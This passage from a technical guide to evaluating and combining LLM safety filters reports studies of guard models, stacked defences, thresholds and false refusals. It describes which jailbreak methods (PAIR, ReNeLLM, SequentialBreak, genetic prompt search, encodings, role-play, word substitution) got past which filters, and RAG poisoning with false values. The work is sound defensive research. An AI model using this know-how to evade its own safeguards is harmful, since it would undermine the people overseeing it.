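| 0.50 | 7.5% | 2.4% | 10.8% |

Two harmless prompts illustrate the effect of moving the threshold. Jev gave a score of 0.59 to a question asking what suicide is, and 0.88 to a question about choking an opponent in judo. A threshold of 0.50 blocks both questions, and a threshold of 0.765 blocks only the judo question. Admitting the judo question would take a threshold above 0.88, but the unsafe XSTest prompts had an average score of 0.87.

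The shape of the curve depends on which harmful prompts the test includes. AdvBench prompts scored 0.98 on average, so almost any threshold caught them. A tester who used only AdvBench would have concluded that the threshold hardly mattered and might have set it very high to avoid blocking harmless users. That would have let through many of the less obviously harmful requests in XSTest.

To choose a point on the curve, a developer also needs to know how common harmful requests are and how much damage they do. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 1,000 of them harmful, and the rates in the table apply. Lowering the threshold from 0.765 to 0.50 would prevent about 22 more harmful answers and refuse about 68,000 more harmless requests. Those refusals might be worth it if the harmful answers helped someone build a weapon, but not if they were rude jokes. The real number of refusals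 would probably be much lower, because XSTest's harmless prompts are meant to sound dangerous, unlike most people's questions.

Developers should also check the threshold on prompts they didn't use to choose it. Cognetti and Krishnamachari picked a threshold at which the filter refused no more than 10% of the harmless prompts in 60% of their data. On the remaining 40%, the filter refused 14% of harmless prompts at the same threshold. That 40% contained only about 100 harmless prompts, so chance may explain the difference, but a developer who had promised a limit of 10% would still have to explain the extra refusals.

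### Replacing one filter with another

A replacement test puts each filter in the same position and runs the same attacks against it. Xin and colleagues compared six filters this way, measuring the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that get past the filter at both the input and the output. With the strictest filters, such as Prompt-Guard (a guard model from Meta) and OpenAI's o3 (a general model asked to act as a filter), the pass rate was below 5% in most cases. But the average over all six filters ranged from 3% to 49%, depending on the model and the attack.

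The next table shows why a low pass rate isn't enough to recommend a filter. The two middle columns are for prompts with no jailbreak. The last two are pass rates for the CodeChameleon and PAIR attacks on Mistral 7B. In PAIR, a second model keeps rewriting the request until it works.

| Filter | Harmless prompts flagged | Harmful prompts flagged | PAIR attempts passed | CodeChameleon attempts passed |
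|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 5% | 77% | 18% | 64% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 96% | 9% | 20% |
| Prompt-Guard | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 6% | 47% | 53% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 12% | 97% | 8% | 100% |
| o3 | 14% | 99% | 0% | 0% |

Prompt-Guard blocked every attempt from both attacks, but it also flagged every harmless prompt. A filter that blocks everything would get the same results, so these pass rates are no evidence that Prompt-Guard can recognise an attack. The harmless prompts in this test were on the same topics as the harmful ones, so it may flag everyday questions less often.

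Even among the more selective filters, the ranking depends on the attack. GradSafe stopped 92% of the PAIR attempts and none of the CodeChameleon ones, while InjecGuard stopped all of the CodeChameleon attempts and fewer than half of the PAIR ones. Either filter could come out ahead in a replacement test that uses only one kind of attack. The filters also differ in speed. LlamaGuard took about 0.03 seconds per sample, o3 about 7 and GradSafe about 41.

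For a fair comparison, the filters should also flag the same share of harmless prompts. Xin and colleagues didn't ensure this, so o3 may have had lower pass rates than LlamaGuard partly because its setting was stricter. A developer could lower LlamaGuard's threshold until it flagged 14% of the harmless prompts, as o3 did, and compare the two again.

Cognetti and Krishnamachari did make this adjustment, and it reversed their first result, which had seemed to favor a more elaborate design over Jev's single threshold. The elaborate design blocked prompts that scored 0.90 or more and admitted those below 0.30 without further checks. For prompts in between, it let the model reply and then used Jev to check the reply. At the original settings, this design refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, compared with 10.8% for the single threshold, but let the model answer 5.6% of harmful prompts, compared with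 2.4%. When the researchers raised the single threshold until it also refused 4.0% of harmless prompts, the model answered 4.6% of harmful prompts, slightly fewer than with the elaborate design.

Tuning the elaborate design as well lowered its figure to 3.9%, but this advantage disappeared on new prompts. When the researchers chose thresholds on one part of the data and tested them on the rest, the two designs had identical error rates, and the best version of the elaborate design never used its reply check.

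A removal test suggests why the reply check added so little. Switching it off at the original settings would have raised the number of harmful prompts answered from 40 to 47, out of 720, and cut the number of harmless prompts refused from 10 to 4, out of 250. The check stopped 13 replies, and 6 of them were answers to harmless prompts.

### Including harmless requests in every run

A badly broken filter can look excellent if the tester sends it only attacks. An appendix describes the default behavior of the two simple filters in Hong and colleagues' test platform. The input filter first erases any prompt that doesn't contain a refusal phrase such as "I'm sorry". Ordinary questions rarely contain an apology, so the filter can erase a harmless request for a soup recipe. It then removes the two words on its list, "bomb" and "kill", from the remaining prompts.

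The output filter applies the same rule to replies, replacing any reply that contains no refusal phrase with a refusal. It then blocks any remaining reply that contains one of ten listed words, such as "weapon" or "virus". Either filter can therefore block text that contains none of its listed words. Some harmless text still gets through, probably because the refusal phrases include common wording such as "is not".

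Hong and colleagues tested these filters and other defences on attacks and on harmless multiple-choice questions. The six commercial models in the table answered 89.2% of the questions correctly with no defence.

| Defence | ASR by attempts, without and with the defence | Change in correct answers | Change in refusals of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | 26.5% to 2.7% | −60.6 points | +68.0 points |
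| Back-translation | 26.5% to 4.6% | −78.5 points | +5.3 points |
| Input filter | 26.6% to 9.9% | −69.0 points | +15.0 points |
| SmoothLLM | 26.5% to 22.8% | −2.8 points | No change |

The output filter had the lowest ASR of these defences, but with it on, the models answered only about 29% of the harmless questions correctly. This shows that a filter can achieve a very low ASR by making the system nearly useless. The results are weak evidence about commercial filters, though, because the researchers describe the input filter as deliberately conservative and present both filters as simple baselines.

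Back-translation is a defence that works out a new prompt from the model's reply and uses it in place of the original. It hardly increased refusals, but it ruined more answers than either filter, presumably because the new prompts differed in meaning from the originals. When a filter rewrites text, the tester has to check whether harmless requests still get correct answers, as well as count false refusals.

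A filter's effect on harmless requests also depends on the kind of request. On five open-weight models, SmoothLLM, which sends several randomly altered copies of a prompt, raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.4 points but cut scores on two tests of following written instructions by 13.0 and 13.9 points. A model can still pick the right option from a list despite damage to the prompt that would make it fail a request for three paragraphs in a particular style. The harmless requests in a test should therefore resemble those the product's users make.

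Some of the harmless requests should also go through the same transformations as the attacks, such as the encoding described earlier. A filter that blocks all encoded text will also block programmers and puzzle fans who use codes for harmless reasons.

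## Testing filters in combination

Developers stack filters hoping that one will catch what another misses. How much a second filter helps depends on how many attacks each filter misses and whether they miss the same ones. Two filters that each miss 20% of attacks will together stop every attack if they never miss the same one, but if they always miss the same ones, the second adds only running costs and false refusals.

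### How often two filters fail together

For two filters that read the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the share of harmful inputs that both miss as:

joint miss rate = p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √(p₁ × (1 − p₁) × p₂ × (1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the filters' separate miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses (not the ρ used earlier for repeated attempts). This correlation is 0 when the filters miss inputs independently, and positive when an input that gets past one is more likely than average to get past the other.

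Suppose two filters have miss rates of 0.3 and 0.2. If their misses are independent, both filters miss 0.06 of the inputs. If their misses have a correlation of 0.4, this rises to 0.06 + 0.4 × 0.183, or about 0.13. That is more than twice as many, but it is still well below either filter's own miss rate, so the second filter is worth having. The highest correlation possible with these two rates is about 0.76, which gives 0.20. The weaker filter then adds nothing, because it misses every input that the better one misses.

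*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often filters missed the same actions, using 560 actions that an AI agent might propose and a filter should block. One filter was a set of 174 text-matching rules. The others were language models that read each action and decided whether to allow it. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one of the models missed 10.5%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss the same 1.4% of actions. The observed rate was 1.3%. Two of the models each missed 10.5%, so the expected overlap was 1.1%, but they both missed the same 5.2% of actions. By the formula, their correlation was about 0.43.

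A filter's accuracy on its own poorly predicted how much it added to a combination. Adding a pack of rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, when actions passed to a human also count as misses. But none of the newly caught actions had got past any group of three models, so the pack added nothing to those groups.

These correlations come from a fixed collection of actions, with no attacker adapting to the filters. The rules also had an advantage because their developers had tuned them on part of the collection and patched them after seeing another part. The rules missed 52.9% of 87 actions from an unfamiliar domain. Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches.

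### Factorial designs

The formula covers two filters. With more than two, the direct approach is a full factorial design, which tests every combination of filters switched on and off. This takes 2ᵏ configurations for *k* filters, or 8 for three filters, 128 for seven and 1,024 for ten. The design uses its runs efficiently because every configuration helps to measure every filter's effect. With three filters, for example, each filter is on in four of the eight configurations and off in the other four.

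The invented example of filters A and B in the discussion of addition and removal is a small factorial test. The table gives the number of failures in 100 harmful requests.

| Invented data | B off | B on |
|---|---|---|
| A off | 40 | 12 |
| A on | 10 | 8 |

Filter A prevents 30 failures when filter B is off and 4 when B is on. Statisticians call this difference an interaction, and *Factorial Designs at Two Levels* calculates it from the effect of one factor at each level of the other. A's average effect is 17 failures prevented, which is far from its effect in either case.

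The proportion of failures a filter removes is a better test of overlap than the count. Without filter B, filter A removes 30 of 40 failures, or three quarters. If A worked independently of B, it would also remove three quarters of the 12 failures that remain with B on, which is 9. The counts would therefore show an interaction even if the filters didn't overlap. With B on, A actually removes only 4 of the 12, and this drop from three quarters to a third is the sign of overlap.

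*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases* (He, 2026) reports a full factorial test on a system that answers questions about UK building rules by looking up documents. The attacker plants documents with false values, such as the wrong width for an escape stair. One defence removes documents that aren't on an approved list, another checks facts in the system's database of relationships, and a third compares the finished answer with its cited evidence.

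Six of the seven defended configurations reduced attack success enough to meet a target He had set in advance. However, every configuration with the answer check met it by refusing 69% to 80% of the questions under attack, and the check lowered accuracy by up to 74 points when there was no attack. The check never flagged an answer as contradicting the evidence, only as unconfirmed. The approved list caused no measurable loss of accuracy in the same setup. A test of the full stack alone would have shown a low attack success rate without revealing that one layer was refusing most of the questions under attack. This is a master's thesis on a single system, and He concludes that the layers interacted too strongly to measure each one's separate contribution.

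When 2ᵏ configurations are too many, a partial (or fractional) factorial design tests a chosen subset. Purdue University's *Two-Level (2k) Factorial Designs* lists screening, a first pass to find which factors matter, as a common use for both full and partial designs. With three filters, A, B and C, a tester could run each filter alone and all three together, which takes four configurations instead of eight. To estimate A's effect, the tester averages the results for "A alone" and "all three" and subtracts the average for "B alone" and "C alone".

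Testing only four configurations can give a misleading result for A. B and C are either both on or both off in the two configurations that include A, and exactly one of them is on in the other two. If B and C interact, the calculation will count the effect of that interaction as an effect of A. A partial design like this is therefore a poor choice when the tester mainly wants to know whether filters overlap. With seven filters, a more useful subset might be the 37 configurations with zero, one, two, six or all seven filters on.

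Some combinations of filters can't run. *NRT-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents in simulated control rooms, has ten optional guardrails in a fixed order. Some require others to be on, and the simulator rejects any configuration that breaks these rules. With all ten off, a basic action classifier and a simulated human approval step remain, so the "no guardrails" baseline still has some protection. Studies also differ in how they measure each layer's contribution. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) classifies 19 layered defences against prompt injection by the method used, and these methods include testing layers in isolation, removing layers, and testing every subset.

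### When the order changes the result

Filters that only block can run in any order without changing what gets through, provided they all read the same text. The order affects only how much time and compute they use, so developers usually put the least demanding filters first. When a filter rewrites the prompt, the order can also affect protection.

Luo and Han tested two filters in both orders. Self-reminder adds text that tells the model to answer responsibly, and in-context defence adds examples of refusals. Attack success fell by 21.9% on average when self-reminder was applied first and by 30.5% when it was applied second. Applying it second also lowered the quality score of ordinary answers more, by 13.9% instead of 9.7%.

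The average makes this effect look more general than it is. It covers five attacks on two models, GPT-3.5 and Vicuna, and nearly two thirds of the gap comes from one attack on GPT-3.5. That attack succeeded on 78% of requests in one order and 22% in the other. On Vicuna, it succeeded on at least 99% of requests in either order. A tester who finds an order effect should check which attacks and models produce it before changing the order in a product.

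### Choosing a combination in stages

Testing every subset of Luo and Han's 15 defences would take 32,768 configurations before considering their order, so the researchers narrowed the field with a four-step procedure called CASCADE:

1. Group similar attacks, give every attack in a group the same query budget, and keep the most effective ones. Five of the 19 attacks remained.
2. Measure how each defence, alone or with others at the same point in the chain, affects the quality of ordinary answers, and drop the most damaging.
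3. Run the five attacks against the surviving configurations, and pick the best for security, answer quality and memory use at each point in the chain.
4. Combine those picks along the whole chain, drop the combinations that do most damage to ordinary answers, and attack the rest.

The next table shows results from the third step for filters that block prompts. ASR is measured per seed request at a fixed query budget, and the reduction is an average over the five attacks on Vicuna and GPT-3.5. "Utility" is how often a judge model rates the system's answers above those of a reference model on ordinary instructions, so a 10% loss doesn't mean that the system refuses 10% of requests. WildGuard, GPT-OSS-safeguard and Prompt Guard 2 are guard models. The perplexity filter blocks text to which a language model assigns a low probability.

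| Input filters | Reduction in ASR | Change in utility |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 19.2% | −8.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| GPT-OSS-safeguard | 70.1% | −6.7% |
| WildGuard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-safeguard | 82.3% | −7.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| All three guard models | 94.2% | −9.9% |
| All three and the perplexity filter | 95.4% | −11.5% |

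The third guard model adds 7.5 points of protection with almost no loss of utility. The perplexity filter then adds 1.2 points of protection but lowers utility by 1.6 points. On its own, the filter cut the success rate of DSN, an attack that appends a computed string to the request, from 93% to 1% on Vicuna. But the three guard models had already reduced DSN's success rate to zero, so the filter added no protection against the attack it was best at stopping.

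The filter's small benefit came against ReNeLLM, an attack in which a language model rewrites the request and hides it inside another task. Adding the filter lowered ReNeLLM's success rate from 16% to 10% on Vicuna and from 26% to 21% on GPT-3.5. An addition test would have missed this benefit, because neither the perplexity filter nor Prompt Guard 2 lowered ReNeLLM's success rate on Vicuna when used alone. The rate was 91% with no filter, 94% with either filter, and 86% with both. The attack could make 80 calls per request and needed only one to succeed, so a filter that stops some of the calls may have no visible effect until another filter stops most of the rest.

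Luo and Han recommend three combinations for different priorities.

| Priority | Filters | Reduction in ASR | Change in utility | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-safeguard on prompts; self-reminder; Llama Guard 3, WildGuard and GuardReasoner on replies | 97.4% | −9.2% | 2.16 seconds |
| Answer quality | Prompt Guard 2 and GPT-OSS-safeguard on prompts; Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard on replies | 94.6% | −7.8% | 0.48 seconds |
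| Low memory | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard on prompts | 86.7% | −9.6% | None |

The security combination isn't the one with the lowest ASR. Another reached 98.2%, but its utility loss was 14.3%.

How much the input and output filters overlap depends on the attack. Take the combination for answer quality on Vicuna. With only its input filters, ReNeLLM succeeded on 48% of requests, and with only its output filters, on 11%. With both, it succeeded on 4%, slightly below the 5% that multiplying the two rates would predict. SequentialBreak, which buries the request in a series of questions or a game, succeeded on 19% with the input filters and 56% with the output filters. Multiplying gives 11%, but with both sets on, the attack still succeeded on 20%. The output filters apparently caught nothing that the input filters had missed. (Multiplying is only a rough guide here, because these rates also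 reflect the model's own refusals and the attacker's repeated tries.)

The combinations remained effective on two newer small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, when tested with 200 harmful requests from a different collection. The security combination reduced attack success by 100% on GPT-5.4-mini and by 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. SequentialBreak still succeeded on 16.5% of requests to the Gemini model, down from 99.5%.

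An average of percentage reductions can hide a weakness to one attack. On GPT-5.4-mini, ReNeLLM succeeded on 21.5% of requests with the low-memory combination and on none with the combination for answer quality, yet the two combinations' average reductions were close, at 90.4% and 92.3%. The average counts a drop from 2% to 0.5% as a larger reduction (75%) than a drop from 52% to 21.5% (59%). The low-memory combination refused fewer harmless prompts, 1.2% of those in XSTest on both models, compared with 7% to 8% for the other two combinations.

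Luo and Han state several limits of their study. They tested only single user messages. They chose the five attacks by their success on undefended models, so an attack designed to beat a particular filter might not have been selected. They left out the strongest commercial models because almost no attack worked on them in trial runs. Choosing the best filters at each point and then combining them can also miss a good combination whose filters look mediocre alone, as the perplexity filter did against ReNeLLM.

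### Three questions about one stack

Alotaibi and Ahmed gave their attacker more freedom. Their main attack was a genetic search that surrounded each of 100 harmful requests with fluent framing sentences and repeatedly refined them. It started from prompts that had already worked on the model without safeguards, then optimised them separately against each of seven safeguards. The target was again Vicuna. The researchers chose it because it refuses little, and they needed the filters to fail sometimes to test whether they failed together.

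They argue that "do these filters fail together?" can mean three different things, and that answering it in one sense doesn't answer it in the others.

| Question | What the tester sends | What the answer describes |
|---|---|---|
| Do two filters fail on the same harmful requests? | Prompts optimised separately against each filter | Which requests an adaptive attacker can get past both |
| Do they fail on the same inputs? | The same prompts to both | The joint miss rate in the formula |
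| How often does the assembled system fail? | Prompts optimised against the whole stack | The risk that a deployed system faces |

None of the fifteen pairs of safeguards without the guard model failed on the same requests measurably more than two attacks on an unprotected model did. The pairs had correlations of 0.49 to 0.65, while repeated runs of the same search against the model with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62. Five pairs exceeded that average, but by at most 0.026, and the baseline itself varied between 0.56 and 0.66. The pairs' correlations therefore don't show on their own that the safeguards share many weaknesses.

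Much of the correlation came from differences in how easily the requests succeeded. In an invented example, half of a test's requests are easy, and two filters each miss 50% of the easy requests and 10% of the hard ones. Each filter misses 30% overall. Even if the filters work independently on each request, both will miss 13% of requests, more than the 9% (0.3 × 0.3) predicted from their overall rates. The easy requests create this correlation, so replacing one filter with a very different one wouldn't remove it. When the researchers adjusted for how easily each request had succeeded against the undefended model, 71% of the average correlation disappeared.

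To test whether the safeguards failed on the same inputs, the researchers sent 800 optimised prompts through each one. The likelihood filter, which works much like a perplexity filter, and one of the two probes that read the model's activations had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts. Two other safeguards blocked 7 and 30 prompts, while the guard model blocked 786. A tester who compared the safeguards only with each other could have mistaken two inactive filters for two filters with the same blind spot. Sending the same prompts to the unprotected model distinguishes the two cases.

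For the third question, the researchers ran the search against all the safeguards in the stack together. They compared the result with a prediction based on the separate tests, counting a request as successful only if it had got past every safeguard individually. All figures in the table are ASRs by attempts.

| Safeguards in the stack | Best one alone | Predicted | Assembled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter and token-anomaly filter | 72% | 65% | 72% |
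| Both activation probes | 73% | 67% | 75% |
| Middle-layer probe and refusal-priming prompt | 73% | 67% | 76% |
| Token-anomaly filter and voting over altered prompts | 65% | 59% | 66% |
| All six without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven | 3% | 2% | 2% |

None of the four pairs of filters did better than the stronger filter in the pair. The stack of six did better than its strongest filter, but by less than half the margin predicted from the separate tests. With all seven filters, the guard model left too few successful attacks for a meaningful comparison.

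Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and result to interactions between the safeguards, but luck in the search may explain much of it. Two searches of the unprotected model each succeed on about 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62. The joint-failure formula then gives a rate of about 67% for both succeeding. Someone who treated the two runs as two filters would predict that ASR for the pair, when the true rate is still 74%. This 7-point gap is about the same as the gaps for the real pairs. Whichever explanation is right, the formula predicts too low an ASR, and a developer shouldn't rely on it.

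The unprotected model refused 8 of 100 harmless prompts. The seven safeguards, tested one at a time, refused 60 different prompts in total, but the full stack refused 83, including 23 that every safeguard had let through on its own. Luck can't explain these false refusals, because nobody was searching for harmless prompts that would fail. The refusal-priming prompt changes the model's instructions, and the voting method replaces the user's prompt with altered copies, so together they can cause refusals that neither causes alone. On a second set of 400 harmless prompts, chosen to be easy to refuse by mistake, the stack refused 398.

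Stacking filters can still limit the damage from failures it doesn't prevent. For example, the chatbot in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* leaked minor details but not its secrets.

### Why a "strong" filter may not stay strong

Under the genetic search, the guard model was the most effective single filter, cutting attack success from 74% to 3%. Voting over altered prompts lowered it only to 65%, and the other five filters made no detectable difference.

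The researchers then repeated the test with a different attack, in which a language model reads the target's reply and rewrites its own prompt. The new attack made about 24 attempts to improve each prompt, compared with 720 for the genetic search. With so few attempts, it did much worse against the other safeguards, but its success against the guard model rose to 19%. It got past the guard model in 55 cases where the genetic search had failed, and the reverse happened in only 6.

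This is likely because the genetic search leaves the harmful request intact and varies the sentences around it, and the guard model flags the result as an attempted jailbreak. The attacking model instead rewrites the request itself until the guard classifies it as harmless.

On this evidence, the guard stopped nearly everything from one attacker but made no detectable difference to another. The second attack succeeded on 22% of attempts with no safeguard and 19% with the guard, and the confidence interval for the latter, 15% to 24%, includes 22%. Alotaibi and Ahmed say that the guard is still useful because 81% of the rewritten attacks failed against it, but 78% failed without it. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the guard if, as in the genetic search, the attacks against it started from prompts that had already beaten the unprotected model.

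Other safeguards varied even more. The next table gives the share of harmful prompts that three of them blocked. The "fixed string" is a single computed string added to every request.

| Safeguard | Plain requests | Fixed string | Genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood filter | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Middle-layer probe | 89% | 22% | 0% |
| Guard model | 98% | 98% | 96% |

A filter's effect also depends on the target model. With identical prompts, the voting method cut attack success on Vicuna from 76% to 54%, but on Llama 2 the rate was 15% without it and 17% with it. Calling a filter strong therefore means little without specifying the attack and the model it protects.

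### Reconciling the two studies

Luo and Han report combinations that remove more than 90% of attack success with modest drawbacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed report that most safeguards add almost nothing and that a full stack refuses most harmless prompts. The two studies used different stacks and attacks, so their findings conflict less than they seem to.

The successful combinations consist mostly of guard models. Alotaibi and Ahmed used only one guard model, and it provided nearly all the protection in their main test. Luo and Han's other defences were also weak, since the perplexity filter and the four prompt-rewriting methods each reduced attack success by only 2% to 19% on their own.

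Most of Luo and Han's attacks used templates or strings prepared in advance, while Alotaibi and Ahmed's searches adapted to each defence. This explains why filters that look for improbable text appear valuable in one study and useless in the other. In both studies, such a filter stopped nearly every attempt that only added a computed string to the request. But it did nothing against an attack of Luo and Han's that combined a computed string with a template. It also fails against fluent prompts, which an adaptive attacker will use as soon as the strings stop working.

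Luo and Han also found that attacks that rewrite the request, like the second attack, can get past guard models. On Vicuna, using WildGuard as an input filter cut DSN's success rate to 3%, but ReNeLLM, which rewrites requests, still succeeded 60% of the time.

The losses in usefulness differ partly because the studies measured different things. Luo and Han scored answers to everyday instructions and removed the most damaging defences early on. Alotaibi and Ahmed used harmless prompts written as counterparts to the harmful ones, and kept all seven safeguards, including a refusal-priming prompt that by itself led to 39% false refusals. Luo and Han's security combination also adds a safety reminder to the prompt, yet it refused only about 8% of XSTest's harmless prompts on the newer models. The test prompts, the models and the wording of the reminder all differ, so the results don't show which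 of these kept refusals low.

The studies disagree about whether adding more layers to a good guard model is worthwhile. In Luo and Han's tests, adding two more guard models to WildGuard raised the reduction in attack success from 79.9% to 94.2%. Alotaibi and Ahmed found no measurable benefit from adding six other safeguards to their guard model, though it had left little to improve. Neither study tested several guard models against an attacker optimising prompts to beat all of them at once. The correlated misses that Yang found between language models, and the overlap on SequentialBreak, are reasons to expect a smaller benefit in that case. Running the genetic search and the rewriting attack against Luo and Han's recommended combinations would test this directly.

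## Deciding whether a mitigation works

The guard model that let through 3% of one attacker's attempts and 19% of another's would look excellent or mediocre depending on which attacker the developer tried. The measured success of any fix depends on the choice of attacks in the same way. The attacks a developer already knows are the easiest to rerun, and they are also the ones a fix is most likely to stop.

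### From a failure to a tested fix

Getting from a failure to a fix that deserves some trust takes six steps:

1. Identify the class of transformation that caused the failure.
2. Choose a fix that suits the cause.
3. Rerun the same variants, including those that didn't fail.
4. Run variants from classes that played no part in building the fix.
5. Run harmless requests, with and without the same transformations.
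6. Let an attacker who knows about the fix try to get around it.

A successful variant often combines several changes, so finding the cause takes extra runs. If a bank's assistant discloses a balance in reply to a translated role-play, the tester should try the translation and the role-play separately, several times each. Training the model to resist role-play would achieve little if the translation alone was enough to cause the disclosure.

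The cause of a failure narrows the choice of fix. If the model understands a kind of input that its safety training didn't cover, the developer can train it on variants of that kind of input. If a guard model missed the request, the developer can retrain the guard model or add another filter without changing the main model's behaviour. If the guard model scored the missed variants just below its threshold, lowering the threshold may be enough, and the developer can use saved scores to estimate the effect.

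Removing permissions limits the damage a prompt can do without making the model harder to persuade. A US government notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists "least privilege" among the measures organisations have begun to apply to AI agents. Least privilege means giving a system only the access its task requires. A bank's assistant that can open only the logged-in customer's account can't look up anyone else's balance, however someone words the request. Prompt variants may still get the model to try, so the tester should count completed disclosures, not attempts. The tester also has to check that the assistant can still do its ordinary work.

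Rerunning the old variants catches a fix that doesn't work at all, perhaps because nobody switched it on in the live system. It can't show much more, since a filter that had only memorised those variants would score perfectly. The moderation studies used a stricter test, trying retrained models on new examples of the same kinds of alteration. It is stricter still to hold out a whole class of alteration. If a developer trains a filter on translations and paraphrases, and it also stops more encoded requests than before, it has probably learned something about the requests themselves.

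The developer has to set the held-out variants aside before working on the fix, and use them sparingly. A developer who tries ten fixes and keeps the one with the best held-out score has used the held-out set to build the fix, even though none of its variants were in the training data. A second held-out set, used only once at the end, avoids this.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A bank's assistant sometimes discloses other customers' details when the request is a translation or a paraphrase. The developer retrains the guard model on such variants, and the attack success rate (ASR) by attempts on those variants falls from 20% to 2%.

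The developer also has 200 held-out variants, which use encodings and format changes. Each comes from a different seed request, so no request counts twice. Of these variants, 40 produce a failure before the fix and 28 do afterwards.

| 200 held-out variants (invented data) | Fails after the fix | Safe after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Failed before the fix | 24 | 16 |
| Safe before the fix | 4 | 156 |

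The fix repaired 16 variants, and 4 that had been safe now fail. The other 180 gave the same result both times, so they don't help to decide whether the change made things better or worse. The exact McNemar test uses only the 20 that changed. If the fix had no effect, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The test asks how often 20 tosses would give a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4:

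p = 2 × (1 + 20 + 190 + 1,140 + 4,845) / 2²⁰ ≈ 0.012

The numbers in brackets count the ways of getting 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 heads in 20 tosses, and the 2 in front accounts for equally uneven splits in the other direction. A result this lopsided would happen by luck about once in 85 tests, so the improvement is probably real. A standard test that ignored the pairing and treated the two runs as separate samples, with 40 failures in one and 28 in the other, would have given a *p* of about 0.11, and the developer might have dismissed a useful fix.

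The developer may conclude that the fix reduces failures on encodings and format changes, which were held out of training, as well as on the kinds of variant in its training data. The reduction on the held-out variants is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 10. But the fix removed only 30% of the failures on those variants, compared with 90% on the training variants, so most of the improvement didn't carry over. The 2% failure rate was measured on the training variants, so the developer shouldn't publish it as the system's failure rate.

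The 14% rate also isn't what an attacker would face, because the 200 variants existed before the fix and someone trying to get around it would write new ones. The *p*-value doesn't account for this, because it applies only to variants like those in the test.

The 4 new failures may be noise, since Larsen found that a model's reply to an unchanged request can vary from run to run. The mitigation may also have caused them, for example if retraining made the guard model worse at reading tables. Running each of those 4 variants twenty times on both versions would usually show which explanation is right.

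Noise is more misleading if the developer reruns only the 40 known failures. If each one fails 70% of the time, about 28 would fail again on the unchanged system, and the developer could mistake the drop from 40 to 28 for an improvement. Running all 200 variants prevents this mistake, because some variants that were safe in the first run will fail by chance in the second and offset the apparent repairs.

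The fix also raised false refusals from 1% to 4% of harmless requests. If the assistant receives 100,000 requests a day, and 100 of them are attacks like the held-out ones, the fix prevents about 6 disclosures a day and refuses about 3,000 more harmless requests. As with a change of threshold, whether the fix is worthwhile depends on how much harm a disclosure does.

The extra refusals may also mean that retraining only made the guard model stricter about everything. To find out, the developer can lower the old guard model's threshold until it refuses 4% of harmless requests, as the retrained one does, then run the held-out variants through it. If it also lets 28 through, retraining worked no better on these classes than lowering the threshold.

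### Filters trained on generated variants

Anthropic has made the best-documented attempt to train filters on systematic variants. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes two guard models, one for prompts and one for replies, that block help with weapons of mass destruction. A written list of permitted and forbidden topics, the "constitution", defines what to block. For instance, it allows an explanation of school chemistry but not advice on purifying restricted chemicals.

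To produce the training data, a language model without refusal training writes harmful and harmless requests, along with replies, on each topic in this list. Software then transforms them by translation, paraphrase and known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination, and another model generates further attacks. The filter for replies scores the text as the main model writes it, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through. The filters generally performed better when their training data contained more kinds of transformation.

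Anthropic first tested a prototype by offering people up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on nearly every question in a domain. It invited 405 participants, and the 183 who were active spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one. None of their 113 reports got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, and the best reports mostly exploited the judge's scoring. Some participants reworded the questions to look harmless, and others drew out answers that scored well because they were very long. One apparent success exposed a software error that let the system send up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged the reply. Such errors are a good reason to test a mitigation through the product's own interface.

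The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude, which made it impractical to deploy. The team then built filters that needed less compute and had a longer list of permitted topics, and tested them on chemical weapons. The test set included 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques and transformations that were absent from the training data. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time against the model alone and less than 5% of the time with the filters.

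The results carried over much better here than in the invented example, though two details weaken this finding a little. All 5,681 attempts targeted the same ten questions, so they provide far less evidence than the same number of independent attempts would. The team also chose the filters' thresholds to catch as many attempts as possible in its jailbreak dataset, which apparently included the held-out ones. This second problem is probably minor, because choosing two thresholds leaves little room for overfitting.

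In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and the filters added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post about the research, notes that the rise in refusals was not statistically significant. But a sample with so few refusals can't rule out a somewhat larger rise, and Sharma and colleagues saw a clearer increase on questions about chemistry. When they applied the improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

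The final step, testing against attackers who could adapt, was a public challenge in February 2025. Over seven days, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The successful strategies included encodings, role-play and harmless substitutes for telltale words. These were all familiar classes, so training on a class of transformation had evidently not blocked every attack that used it.

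### The 2026 successor

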